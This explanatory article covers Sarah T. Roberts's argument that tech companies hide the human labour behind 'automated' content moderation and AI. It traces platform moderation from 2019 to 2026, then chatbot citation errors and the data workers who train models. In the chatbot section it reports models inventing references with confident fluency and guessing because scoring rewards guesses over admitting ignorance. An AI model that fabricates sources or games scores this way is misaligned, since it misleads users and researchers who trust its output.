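# Sarah T. Roberts's criticism of how the technology industry describes AI

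## Roberts's research and the argument about AI

Sarah T. Roberts, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), studies the people that social media companies pay to screen what users post. Drawing on that research, she argues that technology companies oversell artificial intelligence and present it as self-running, which hides the workers who do part of the job and the executives who decide how it is done. She first made this argument about social media platforms, then extended it to chatbots in a 2023 interview with the UCLA magazine Blueprint and to the politics of Silicon Valley in a 2025 podcast from The Creative Process.

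Roberts spent fifteen years as an information technology professional. In 2014 she received a doctorate in library and information science from the University of Illinois, with a dissertation titled *Behind the Screen: The Hidden Digital Labor of Commercial Content Moderation*. In 2019 Yale University Press published her book *Behind the Screen: Content Moderation in the Shadows of Social Media*, the first book-length ethnography of this work. Her UCLA faculty profile, *Sarah T. Roberts*, credits her with coining the term "commercial content moderation" and with co-founding the UCLA Center for Critical Internet Inquiry, which she directs with Safiya Noble, a scholar of search engines. Roberts was a staff researcher at Twitter in 2022, after she had published the book and her main essays on AI and moderation.

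### Who moderates, and for whom

Commercial content moderation is the paid screening of what users post, usually by contractors who apply a platform's rules. The word "commercial" distinguishes it from volunteers' unpaid moderation on forums. Roberts wanted a name for it partly because public debate kept overlooking it. After the 2016 US election, most discussion of social media companies was about automated systems, but Roberts wrote that "algorithms are not the whole story" in *Social Media's Silent Filter*, an article for The Atlantic.

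Roberts's interest dates from the summer of 2010, when she read a short New York Times article about call-center workers in rural Iowa who reviewed posts for various websites. In The Tech Humanist Show's *Episode 12* (2020), an interview with the host Kate O'Neill, she recalled showing the article to colleagues and professors, some of them experts on the internet. Many doubted that the big platforms screened posts at all. Once she had shown that they did, people argued that computers must be doing it. Roberts said that humans did nearly all of the screening in 2010.

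Roberts spent about eight years gathering the evidence. Workers had signed non-disclosure agreements, and she had to find some who would break them. She started with the moderators and only later reached senior people at the companies.

A moderator compares a post, often one that a user has flagged, with the platform's internal rules and decides whether it stays up. The decision is hard because it depends on context. Footage from a war zone may break a rule on violence and still deserve an exception because an advocacy group posted it to draw attention to the conflict. Roberts (2021) reports in *Abuse*, a chapter on how platforms remove images of child sexual abuse, that every moderator she had spoken to in nine years of research had dealt with such images. A 2019 New Yorker introduction, which Le Crosnier reposted in *Articles repérés par Hervé Le Crosnier*, put the number of moderators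 above one hundred thousand and described low wages and a heavy emotional toll.

Roberts found four ways in which companies arranged content moderation. Some moderators rode the company bus from San Francisco to the headquarters of a large platform, which the book disguises as "MegaTech". They worked in the same complex as the engineers, but they were contractors and had badges of a different color. People from at least six companies have since told Roberts that MegaTech must be theirs. Other moderators worked for outside firms in call centers, first in places like Iowa and Florida and then in India, Malaysia and the Philippines. Small specialist agencies sold moderation to businesses with no expertise in social media, and some wrote cheerful posts for a client's page as well as deleting racist ones. The fourth arrangement was piecework on sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where a worker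 earns a small sum for each image or decision.

Content moderators were scattered, so outsiders had trouble seeing the workforce as a whole. Firms used different names for the job. Companies kept the rules that moderators applied secret for years, until advocacy groups and the threat of regulation pushed them to publish some of them. Users could not easily notice the work either, because they could not see posts that had been successfully deleted.

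Why companies preferred it this way is harder to document, but part of the answer probably lies in American law, which Roberts discusses at length. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 lets a platform redistribute what users submit without liability for most of it, and leaves the platform free to decide what to remove. Congress wrote it with internet service providers in mind, firms that mostly passed data along. Roberts said in the O'Neill interview that social media companies have continued to describe themselves as messengers, even though YouTube, for example, pays its successful creators and runs studios for them. A large staff deciding what the public may see does not fit that description well.

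### The argument in four steps

Roberts brought her argument about AI together in "Your AI Is a Human", a chapter in the MIT Press collection *Your Computer Is on Fire*. The title is deliberately blunter than the argument. Mullaney, Peters and colleagues (2021) framed every essay in the collection as a flat statement of fact because they thought critics of computing had hedged too much. Zachary Loeb's review, *Burn It All*, summarizes Roberts's claim as being that many products sold as AI rely on people sitting at computers. Loeb also quotes the chapter's judgment that the industry's "solutionist disposition toward AI everywhere is aspirational at its core", meaning that companies that present AI as the answer to everything are describing the automation they hope to have.

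Set out in order, the reasoning goes like this:

1. A company presents a system as automatic.
2. People do part of the work.
3. Hiding those people makes the product look more capable and the labor look cheap.
4. Calling the result "the algorithm's" also hides the managers who set the rules.

The public record supports the first step, and Roberts's interviews with workers establish the second. The third and fourth are interpretation and need more argument.

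Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, for example, told Congress in March 2021 that AI did more than 95% of the company's hate speech removals. AEI's *The Use of AI in Online Content Moderation* starts from this statement. The figure is a share of what Facebook took down. It does not show how much hate speech stayed up, or how many people labeled examples to train the software. For terrorist content, Zuckerberg gave a figure of 98 or 99%, but he said that AI "identified" the material, which leaves open who decided to remove it.

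Roberts told a general audience that the technology industry oversells AI when she appeared on the comedian Adam Conover's podcast *Factually* in December 2019. The phrase "oversold fantasy of artificial intelligence", often attached to that appearance, comes from Earwolf's episode description, *A.I. Doesn't Run the Internet; Exploited Humans Do, with Sarah T. Roberts* (2019). The producers wrote it, so it is not a quotation from Roberts.

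The best-supported step in the argument is that people do part of the work. Roberts heard this from the workers themselves, in several countries and under several kinds of contract. She also found that automation created similar jobs. Machine-learning systems need sorted examples to learn from, and Roberts saw companies advertising for people to classify them, which she called "moderation before the fact". This is data work, in which people are paid to label, write, rank or check the material used to train and test AI systems. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *emotional labour offsetting* likewise observes that firms selling automated moderation often obscure the labor that still goes into training their models by claiming to replace people.

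People who break a non-disclosure agreement to give interviews like these may be unhappier or braver than their colleagues, though Roberts notes that some also told her what they valued in the job. Interviews also cannot measure what share of decisions people made at a given company in a given year. But they show that the work existed, how firms organized it and what it was like, which is enough to support the claim that a supposedly automatic system relies on people.

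The third step of the argument concerns what hiding the workers achieves. Others reached the same conclusion separately. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* describes "faux automation", in which badly paid workers smooth over a system's failures, or stand in for a system that does not exist, while the company keeps its reputation for working technology. The journalist Casey Newton offered an explanation for the low pay in a passage from The Verge that Mind Matters (2019) quotes. An employer who thinks of moderation as skilled and psychologically dangerous might hire moderators as full-time staff, but one who expects algorithms to take over soon probably would not. On this account, the forecast of automation holds down pay and conditions years before any automation arrives, whether or not the forecast is correct. The media scholar Lisa Nakamura (2026) has since traced the pattern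 back to the Navajo women who made microprocessors in the 1960s and 1970s, so the argument is not unique to Roberts or limited to social media.

Still, a company could hide its moderators without intending to make its software look more capable. It might swear them to secrecy so that users cannot learn the rules and dodge them, or because it does not want its brand associated with descriptions of what moderators see. It might outsource because outsourcing costs less. The inference therefore holds as a claim about the effect of hiding workers. As a claim about intent, it would need evidence from inside management, and interviews with contractors cannot supply much of that.

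The last step in the argument concerns the managers who set the rules that moderators apply. Experienced workers on Mechanical Turk could often tell which supposedly anonymous company had sent them a batch of images, partly because they recognized its guidelines. Some specialized in this work and kept track of several firms' policies at once. The policies differed because managers at each firm had made different choices. Saying that "the algorithm" removed a post leaves out those choices. Roberts argues that managers in a publicly traded company will favor shareholders' interests over the public's whenever the two diverge.

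After Zuckerberg's 2018 hearings in Congress, where he offered AI as the answer more than thirty times, the Cornell Tech law professor James Grimmelmann put the suspicion more sharply. In a remark reprinted by TechYes, he said AI would not solve Facebook's problems but would solve Zuckerberg's: "getting someone else to take responsibility". *Recovering Tech's Humanity*, an essay in the Columbia Law Review, makes a milder criticism of the legal scholar Tim Wu, who acknowledges the tens of thousands of human reviewers but plays down the companies' role as managers of a worldwide workforce. Neither remark is Roberts's, but both fit her argument, which is about accountability. How persuasive it is depends less on what moderators told her than on whether one agrees that whoever sets a system's rules should answer for its results.

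### Three claims that can come apart

Roberts's criticism combines three claims: that AI depends on hidden labor, that it is less capable than its makers advertise, and that the companies that build and run these systems are responsible for what the systems do. Much of the disagreement about her criticism comes from treating these claims as one. Someone who shows that a system works well has answered only the claim about capability.

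*Abuse* discusses one such case, PhotoDNA, a tool that the computer scientist Hany Farid developed after a 2008 meeting with Microsoft, other technology firms and the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. It converts each known image of child sexual abuse into a hash, a sort of digital fingerprint, and compares every new upload with the stored set. It still finds a match when someone has edited or compressed the picture. Farid reported that in 2016, with a database of about 80,000 images, PhotoDNA removed more than ten million images without a disputed takedown. Roberts accepts that it works and that it has spared moderators from reviewing known images, which is among the hardest parts of the job.

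PhotoDNA, then, does this task as advertised, but it still depends on human labor. It can match only images already in its database, so somebody has to identify each one first, and moderators still encounter newly made material. The companies also remain responsible for accepting unlimited uploads, a decision the filter did not change. Farid recalled hearing throughout that first meeting how difficult it was to remove the images without interfering with the firms' business interests. Roberts takes this to mean that the obvious alternatives, such as slowing uploads or paying for more human review, were never open for discussion.

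Roberts's doubts about AI's capability in the same chapter are narrower than the title "Your AI Is a Human" might suggest. She wrote that AI could not yet reliably take over moderation in full, for technical and economic reasons. A new post combines words, images and cultural references in a way that no database holds, and having a person judge it was still cheaper. Roberts acknowledged that both conditions could change when she referred to automated tools "that may one day largely supersede" the people who do the work by hand.

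If that happens, half of the third step fails, because hiding the workers cannot exaggerate the powers of a system that really has them. The other half, that hiding workers makes labor look cheap, would still apply to whoever labels the training data. Roberts thinks the question of responsibility would get harder. On The Tech Humanist Show, O'Neill asked her whether she would welcome more AI in moderation, given what the job does to people, and she agreed that it would be good in theory. But nearly everything she had learned about the platforms came from workers who chose to talk, and she knew of no way to get an algorithm to contact a journalist. Outsiders would instead need access to the code, which she expected to be much harder to get than an interview.

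## Whether AI would replace content moderators, 2019 to 2026

Roberts was the guest on *Why big companies will never get content management right*, an episode of the Vergecast podcast that The Verge released on July 2, 2019. The Verge's excerpt from the episode, *Why AI can't fix content moderation*, has her most specific statements about how far automation would go.

Roberts first explained why a company might want to replace moderators with AI. She told the host, Nilay Patel, that algorithms "don't form a union", press for better conditions or leak stories to journalists and academics. She also thought much of the job was suited to automation. The moderators she had studied since 2010 worked through chains of yes-or-no questions: if a post contains this, do that; if it doesn't contain enough of it, skip to a later rule. Engineers could easily turn these chains into software. She said companies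 hoped software could learn from the people they paid to label examples and eventually replace human moderators.

Roberts did not expect AI to replace content moderators entirely. Industry insiders who spoke candidly had told her that they could not envision removing humans entirely, and she agreed. People would still have to train the machines and check their decisions, and users would keep finding ways to trick the software. The outcome would be "at best" a hybrid of people and software. She added that she had seen only an increase in hiring over the past few years, which implied that automation was not yet shrinking the workforce.

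### The pandemic, 2020

The first test was unplanned and came eight months later, on March 16, 2020, when Facebook announced that it would send its moderators home and rely more on AI. Roberts pointed out in Slate's *Fewer Humans Are Moderating Facebook Content* (2020) that Facebook may have had little choice, because Metro Manila, where Facebook, YouTube and Twitter all outsourced moderation, had gone into quarantine about three days earlier. Many moderators could not do the work at home because of privacy agreements and data protection rules, and call centers often did not let workers bring anything onto the floor.

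Companies now had to choose between software that removed too much and a site full of garbage. In *Digital Humanity*, an article she finished the day after Facebook's announcement, Roberts (2020) predicted that companies would remove too much, to protect their brands and comply with the law. Users were already complaining that Facebook had deleted harmless posts, including news about the virus. Facebook blamed a bug, and Guy Rosen, one of its executives, denied that the problem was related to the moderators' departure. Alex Stamos, the company's former security chief, was skeptical.

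In Slate that April, Roberts called the automated tools "a blunt instrument". They worked for spam, copyright violations and known images of child abuse, but she doubted that they could make exceptions for footage from war zones. She wrote that the companies had in effect made "unwitting beta testers of us all" and that the arrangement should not become permanent.

YouTube explained in *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) that it could either limit removals to what its remaining reviewers could handle or let its software "cast a wider net", knowing that this would take down some videos that broke no rules. It chose the second option, and removals more than doubled from the previous quarter. According to TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*, appeals rose from 166,000 to 325,000, and YouTube reinstated 161,000 videos, about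 four times as many as before. The share of appeals that succeeded rose from 25% to 50%.

The number of appeals and their success rate both doubled, which one would not expect if accuracy had held steady. YouTube itself said that it had accepted lower accuracy on violent extremism and child safety. Although half of appeals succeeded, this does not mean that half of all removals were wrong, because uploaders appealed fewer than 3% of removals and those who felt wronged were presumably more likely to appeal.

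Facebook's results were more mixed. The table shows how many posts it acted on in several categories before and after the change, as reported in Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* (2020).

| Category | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, Facebook | 9.6 million | 22.5 million |
| Terrorism, Facebook | 6.3 million | 8.7 million |
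| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | 25.4 million | 15.1 million |
| Suicide and self-injury, Facebook | 1.7 million | 911,000 |
| Suicide and self-injury, Instagram | 1.3 million | 275,000 |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation, Instagram | about 1 million | 479,000 |

Rosen (2020), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*, attributed the rise in hate speech removals to new automation in Spanish, Arabic and Indonesian and improved detection in English. In volume, software more than made up for the missing moderators. It is unclear how many of those 22.5 million posts broke the rules. Appeals would normally give some idea, but Facebook could not always offer them that spring, and they fell to near zero in every category. Without any appeal, Facebook did restore 533,000 posts that it had removed under its terrorism rules. One would expect software applying those rules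 to misclassify documentation of a war as propaganda, but the total doesn't show what the restored posts contained.

Facebook removed too little suicide and self-injury content, the opposite of the failure Roberts had predicted. Rosen wrote that the company relied heavily on people to review this content, and that with fewer reviewers it had acted on fewer posts. On Facebook itself, the decline had started earlier, from 5 million posts at the end of 2019, so the shortage of reviewers cannot explain all of it. The effect of the shortage is clearer on Instagram, where the number of posts acted on fell by almost four fifths in the spring. It was back at 1.3 million in the third quarter, after the company had begun bringing reviewers back, according to Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (2020).

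These figures strongly support Roberts's claim that automated moderation depended on people. They are weaker evidence of what AI could eventually do, because the companies were using 2020 software and had abruptly withdrawn the people it was designed to work with.

### TikTok's cuts

TikTok chose to begin cutting moderation jobs in 2024. That October, it planned cuts to its British safety teams and told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (TBIJ) that automated technologies now removed 80% of the content that broke its rules. In TBIJ's *TikTok plans mass job cuts on UK moderation and safety teams* (2024), John Chadfield of the Communication Workers Union responded that the exploitation of moderators in the Global South lay behind the AI. In August 2025, TikTok put several hundred more British jobs at risk in a reorganization that also affected moderators in South and Southeast Asia, according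 to AFP's *TikTok's UK content moderation jobs at risk in AI shift* (2025). It also cut 150 positions in Berlin, nearly 40% of its German workforce, according to Influencer Marketing Hub's *TikTok’s AI Moderation Gamble Faces German Union Resistance*.

The automated share kept rising. According to the South African news site IT-Online, TikTok removed 175.3 million videos worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, 152.6 million of them (87%) through automated detection. IT-Online's figures for the first quarter of 2026 were 178.0 million out of 184.0 million, or 97%. Other removals fell from 22.7 million to 6.0 million. The sudden change may partly reflect how TikTok counts removals, but the direction matches the company's stated plans.

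Over the same two quarters, TikTok reinstated 8.4 million and then 8.8 million videos, 4.8% of removals both times. If heavier automation had caused a surge in wrongful removals like YouTube's in 2020, that share should have risen. The steady share is probably the best public evidence that the tools had improved since Roberts called them blunt. The evidence is indirect, because a wrongly removed video enters the count only if TikTok reviews it again.

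It is harder to find out what the software missed. A committee of British MPs asked TikTok whether the platform had more or less misinformation than a year earlier. TikTok (2026) replied that it had removed 2.8 million misinformation videos in the last quarter of 2025, up from 1.3 million a year before. That increase could reflect better detection, more misinformation or both. A more useful figure in the same reply is the share of these videos that TikTok removed before anyone had watched them, which rose from 80.1% to 93%. This speed is an advantage of software over a queue of human reviewers.

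In November 2025, the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, said TikTok had "come up empty to show" that the shift to AI would not put users at greater risk, the Welsh news site Nation.Cymru reported. By then, more than 400 London jobs were at stake. TikTok maintained that the changes would make moderation faster and more effective. It also told the committee that most of those affected were not front-line moderators, according to the British radio station LBC, so those jobs cannot all be counted as moderation jobs lost to AI.

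Some of the work also went to other people. TikTok justified the cuts by citing AI, more closely localized teams and "third-party specialists", according to LBC's *TikTok boss defends AI content moderation*. In Berlin, outsourced moderators took over part of the job alongside the software. This resembles the outsourcing that Roberts found in the 2010s.

### Meta's plan and its results

Facebook's parent company, renamed Meta in 2021, went further in March 2026. Meta (2026) announced that it would deploy more advanced AI over the next few years and reduce its reliance on outside vendors. These vendors include the consulting firm Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). The new tools use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, which can apply a written policy to a post instead of only matching the post to labeled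 examples.

Meta would leave it to human experts to write the policies, train and test the AI, and make the highest-stakes decisions, such as those about appeals of disabled accounts and reports to the police. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) added that each AI system would take over only after it had consistently outperformed existing methods in tests.

Meta's plan conflicts with Roberts's 2019 reasoning on one point. She had agreed with Patel that people would always try to defeat the algorithm, and took this as a reason to keep humans involved. Meta listed areas where "adversarial actors are constantly changing their tactics", such as drug sales and scams, among those better suited to technology. Its early results give some support to that view. One system found 5,000 attempts a day to steal users' login details, none of which any review team had caught. Another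 caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. However, the published examples cover scams, impersonation and solicitation, not the war footage and political speech that Roberts considered hardest for a machine.

Language models had already replaced about half of all human review requests at Meta, according to a Financial Times report summarized in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Meta aimed to reach 90% for certain types of content by the end of 2026. The newspaper's sources said the change would save billions of dollars and help pay for the company's AI investments. Meta denied that cost was the reason and cited quality instead.

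A Reuters investigation, *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), described a much broader project at Meta, in which executives explored cutting many teams by as much as 60% and having AI agents do much of the daily work. Zuckerberg retreated on May 19, hours before the first layoffs. Meta laid off 10% of its employees the next day but stopped planning a second round for November. By then employees were in revolt, and internal data suggested that the agents were not delivering the hoped-for productivity gains. The project is a good example of what Roberts calls aspirational automation, since executives planned the cuts before they had the technology to justify them. But it is poor evidence about moderation, a narrower task on which Meta had test results.

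The test results are in dispute. Meta says its newer systems make on average 13% fewer mistakes than humans when they enforce its rules, and find 10% more actual violations. Employees gave The Guardian a very different account in November 2026, which Harrison Dupré (2026) relayed for the technology site Futurism in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. One insider called the change "really a mess". Employees said some teams had shrunk to half or two thirds of their former size and others had vanished. They said the AI often missed nuance, particularly outside English, and took down posts that should have stayed up. Users also had more trouble getting a mistake corrected.

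Both sides have an interest in the answer. Meta wants to justify its spending on AI, and the employees have watched colleagues lose their jobs. But both could be telling the truth. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose human reviewers make 1,000 mistakes on a set of posts, and AI then judges the same posts.

| Language of the posts | Mistakes by humans | Mistakes by AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
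| Major languages | 800 | 600 | −25% |
| Other languages | 200 | 270 | +35% |
| All languages | 1,000 | 870 | −13% |

Mistakes in the other languages rise by 35%, so an employee who handles those languages would see moderation get much worse. The total still falls by 13%, as in Meta's statement, because most of the mistakes were in the major languages to begin with.

It is unknown whether something like this happened at Meta, because Meta's statement gives only the average and the employees offered no error rates. Meta says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, while its earlier systems covered about 80 languages. For people whose language Meta did not cover before, a system that makes many mistakes might still be better than none. But wider coverage doesn't show that the systems are accurate, and error rates for each language would settle much of the argument.

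Meta's tests compare decisions about posts, so they would not settle some of the employees' complaints, which concern what happens after a bad decision. A company can make fewer mistakes and still treat users worse if nobody is available to fix the ones it makes.

### How much human work is left

Roberts was right that moderation would remain a hybrid of human and automated work. Seven years after the interview, TikTok and Meta still employ people to train, check and overrule their systems. But her forecast was cautious, and it would have been correct whether 100,000 moderators remained or 1,000.

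She was also right that moderators' decisions would help automate their jobs. Facebook and YouTube acknowledged in 2020 that they used human reviews to train their software, and by 2026 software was doing a large part of the reviewing. Her description of moderation as a chain of rules that a computer could follow has held up better than her 2020 statement that the tools could not make fine distinctions.

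The growth in hiring did not last, at least at these two companies. AI is only one reason for the cuts. Outsourcing to cheaper workers is another, and a company can also decide to moderate less. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, he dismantled much of its moderation staff without waiting for software to replace them. Roberts later told 404 Media, in *Has Facebook Stopped Trying*, that platforms were gambling on "How little content moderation can we get away with?" Meta, too, had narrowed its automated searches to illegal and severe violations the year before it announced its new AI.

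Readers also cannot infer the size of the remaining workforce from the automated share of removals. At TikTok, the 3% of removals in early 2026 that did not come from automated detection still amounted to about 67,000 videos a day. People may also handle appeals and borderline posts that stay up, which a count of removals does not include. In 2020 Roberts called her six-figure estimate of the worldwide workforce extremely conservative. Without a comparable estimate for 2026, it is hard to say whether the human role is still large or has shrunk to a small group of specialists.

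Replacing moderators with AI also affects how much outsiders can learn. Roberts's remark that algorithms do not leak was a guess about why companies like them, and nothing in the public record shows that TikTok or Meta automated for that reason. The remark has held up well as a point about consequences, because Reuters, The Guardian and the Financial Times all relied on people inside Meta. Regulation now provides some information that doesn't depend on leaks. For example, TikTok reported under the European Union's Digital Services Act that it handled 93.8% of violating content without human review in late 2025, according to Global Dating Insights. That percentage doesn't show why TikTok removed a particular video, which a moderator could sometimes explain.

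## Chatbots: invented references, cheaper work and the people who train them

Roberts became interested in chatbots when people began promoting them as a tool for content moderation. Before ChatGPT was widely used, she tested it by asking for important academic works in her field, where she could judge the answers herself. Fung (2023) reported the result in *The “Lie Factory”*, an article for the UCLA magazine Blueprint.

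ChatGPT first listed a book by one of Roberts's colleagues. She did not recognize about 90% of the references that followed. One recurring author had the surname Roberts but a different first initial. The journals and publishers were real, but when she looked up one article, listed with a volume, issue and page numbers, she found that it did not exist. She called what she had discovered "a big lie factory".

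### Why a chatbot invents references

Developers train a language model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous amount of text. References look much alike, so the model learns their form well. The details of a particular article may appear only a few times in the training text, often too few for the model to learn them. When a user asks for a source, the model can still fill in the form with a surname that often appears near the topic, a journal that publishes on it and a believable year. Without a search tool, the chatbot can't look the article up.

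A model could also answer that it doesn't know. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training and testing discourage this. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, so guessing scores better than admitting ignorance. Developers who select models by such scores end up with models that guess.

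Chatbots guess wrong more often on obscure subjects. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, OpenAI's GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depression, but 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder. Content moderation was a small, young field when Roberts asked about it, so it was probably a hard subject for a chatbot.

Her trial shows that ChatGPT could invent an article that looked convincing to anyone but a specialist, but not how often it did so. An expert can fail to recognize a real article, Roberts described checking only one, and Blueprint doesn't give the prompt, the version of ChatGPT or the number of references. More systematic tests of ChatGPT's early models found rates that were lower than 90% but still very bad. *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews* (Chelli,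 2024) classed 39.6% of references from GPT-3.5 as hallucinated, compared with 28.6% from GPT-4 and 91.4% from Google's chatbot Bard. Another early test, cited in *Faculty-precepted AI-generated clinical cases in preclinical biochemistry*, found that 69% of ChatGPT's references were invented. Of those, 95% named authors who had published relevant work, which is close to what Roberts noticed.

### Invented references in 2026

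The nearest recent equivalent to Roberts's trial is an experiment by Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026), reported in *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*. They gave GPT-5.5 the titles and abstracts of 1,000 papers and asked for 20 relevant references for each, without web search. They could match 78.3% of the references to real publications when the model's reasoning effort was set low, and 84.8% when it was set higher. At the higher setting, just under 7% had no plausible match, though some of those may be real works missing from the databases they searched.

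Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set a harder task, also without search, in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*. They removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked the models to supply it. Across all 26 models, 55.4% of the answers were invented, compared with 35.3% for the five models released in 2026. These rates are probably higher than an ordinary user would see, because in 50 of the passages the removed reference was itself invented, so there was no original paper for the model to recall.

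In the same test, GPT-5.5 named a real paper with a working identifier in 75.8% of its answers, but got every detail right in only 48.1%. Models typically gave the correct first author and made up the rest.

Web search greatly reduces the number of invented references, but it helps less with errors in the details of real ones. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (Hell, Vovk and colleagues, 2026) tested three search-enabled systems from mid-2025 on eight research projects. Only 3% of the references were to papers that did not exist, but 64% were to real papers and had at least one detail wrong. When one project was repeated with the newer ChatGPT Pro 5.5, neither kind of error was found. This is a large improvement, though it was measured on only one project.

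Other results are less encouraging. *GhostCite* (2026) reports invalid citation rates from 14% to 95% across 13 models, and found no consistent benefit from online search. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave three search-enabled models the title and first author of a paper and asked for a formatted reference. Only 50.9% of the references were fully correct, and accuracy was much lower for recent papers than for famous ones. The models apparently still relied on memory when they could have looked the answer up.

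"Lie factory" is therefore a poor description of the best chatbots in 2026, at least with search turned on. It still fits some small models without search, such as Ministral 3B, which invented 98.4% of its references in the biomedical test.

Invented references have become more common in published research. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarizes an audit in The Lancet that found invented references in about one in 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023 and one in 277 in early 2026. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimated that four large collections of papers gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025. This can happen even as models improve. If the error rate halves while the number of references that people take from chatbots quadruples, the number of errors doubles.

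### Neutral tone and false confidence

Roberts told Blueprint that chatbots "present themselves as value-neutral" and that this gives the public a false sense of how truthful they are. This combines a complaint about bias with one about misplaced confidence, but a chatbot could have biased values and still give accurate references, or the reverse. The complaint about misplaced confidence has more evidence. Roberts noticed that ChatGPT began answering immediately, which she thought helped to instill confidence.

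Chatbots sound confident partly because of how people rate their answers during training. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, so a model trained on their ratings learns to sound confident whether or not it is right.

Users miss the errors, including those who ought to catch them. Zhao and colleagues followed biology preprints into journals and found that 85% of the invented references survived editing and peer review. That doesn't prove that a neutral tone fooled anyone, since the authors and reviewers may never have looked at the reference list.

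Developers can change this behavior. In the biomedical test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 refused to supply a reference in 52.1% of its responses, saying it could not give reliable information. It still invented 21.3% of the references it did supply, and 24 of the 26 models rarely or never refused. But the refusals show that false confidence is avoidable, which fits Roberts's broader point that companies are responsible for how their systems behave.

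### "We can live with that"

Roberts thought AI was more likely to "devalue" work than to abolish it, because machines could do a "passable" job of what people do well (the quoted words are Fung's). Her own explanation was that companies want to cut labor costs, and one way is to tell workers that a machine can pretty much replace them. She said the machine makes up citations and writes badly, but the companies' attitude would be "We can live with that."

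Tahlia Kirk, an Accenture technical writer on Google projects, described something very similar in 2025. Her team followed about 400 style guidelines, and the AI tool could not check them all. She had expected this to protect the writers' jobs, but the company was cutting the guidelines to around 200. Kirk suspected that managers would eventually prefer "crappy quality without having to pay us". She was guessing about the layoffs, but the lower standard is what Roberts predicted.

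*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) compared what people do with ChatGPT with what clients ask for on the freelance marketplace Upwork. Between early 2023 and early 2025, postings for content writing fell at more than twice the rate of postings overall. Roberts's forecast of cheaper work may have been too mild for these writers, since fewer postings means some of the work was lost altogether.

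Other freelancers did better. Video and animation postings grew by about a third relative to the marketplace, and customer service gained share even though people often use ChatGPT for it. Postings that involved AI advertised fixed budgets about 52% higher than other postings in the same category and month, and higher hourly rates. The figures don't show what clients actually paid, and the projects may have been more demanding. The researchers work for OpenAI and Upwork, which both benefit from the idea that AI creates work for people.

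Still, those budgets are hard to reconcile with a general fall in the value of work. Roberts's claim seems to fit simple jobs much better than complex ones. Chin and colleagues cite earlier Upwork research which found that simple jobs done with AI became more common but paid less, while demand grew for complex services that include supervising and correcting AI. They also cite a 2024 study by Hui, Reshef and Zhou, which found that employment and earnings fell among freelancers in the categories most exposed to generative AI.

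Her claim also assumed that the machine would remain worse than the person, which is no longer a safe assumption in literature search, the task ChatGPT failed for Roberts. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* (Di Febo, Jeanneret Medina et al., 2026) compared ChatGPT-5 with three specialized AI tools and PubMed, the standard medical database. Three heart specialists, who didn't know which tool had found each article, judged 90% of ChatGPT's articles relevant, the highest proportion of the five tools. ChatGPT also found the largest share of the key papers.

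That is well beyond passable, and the researchers used the free version of a 2025 model. ChatGPT still invented references when they asked for long lists on emerging topics, so someone has to check them. But where AI does the job well, an employer can save money without accepting bad work. Quality then no longer protects workers as Roberts expected, and the abolition of their jobs becomes more plausible than she suggested.

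### The people who train chatbots

Roberts's claim about hidden labor also applies to chatbots, but in a different way. A moderator may make the decision that a platform attributes to software. The people who work on a chatbot prepare the model before a conversation and check how it performed afterwards, but they normally don't write the replies.

The people who train chatbots do three main kinds of work. Some write model answers to sample questions, and the developer trains the chatbot to imitate them. Others compare two or more answers to the same question and pick the best. The developer uses many of these choices to train a scoring program that predicts what people will prefer, then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score higher. A third group tests the chatbot by checking its facts or trying to provoke it into saying something false or dangerous.

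Some of these workers were doing content moderation, Roberts's original subject, under another name. The journalist Billy Perrigo found that OpenAI had used workers in Kenya to help make ChatGPT less toxic, and that the outsourcing company employing them also moderated Facebook. In *Is 'Sweatshop Data' Really Over?* (2025), Perrigo recalls that workers on both projects said they had been diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder because of the job. Job titles can hide the connection between the two kinds of work. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) describes "customer service representatives" who moderate posts, label data and answer customers in the same job.

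The most detailed account of this work in the United States is *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), which belongs to the Communications Workers of America, and the advocacy group TechEquity. Between April and July 2025, the two groups surveyed 160 data workers and interviewed 15 of them. Many worked on Google products through outside firms such as GlobalLogic and Telus.

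Respondents earned a median wage of $15 an hour for a median of 29 paid hours a week, or about $22,600 a year. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for that time. A quarter relied on public assistance, and only 23% had health insurance through their employer. Many still valued the job because they could do it from home, and 34% reported a disability.

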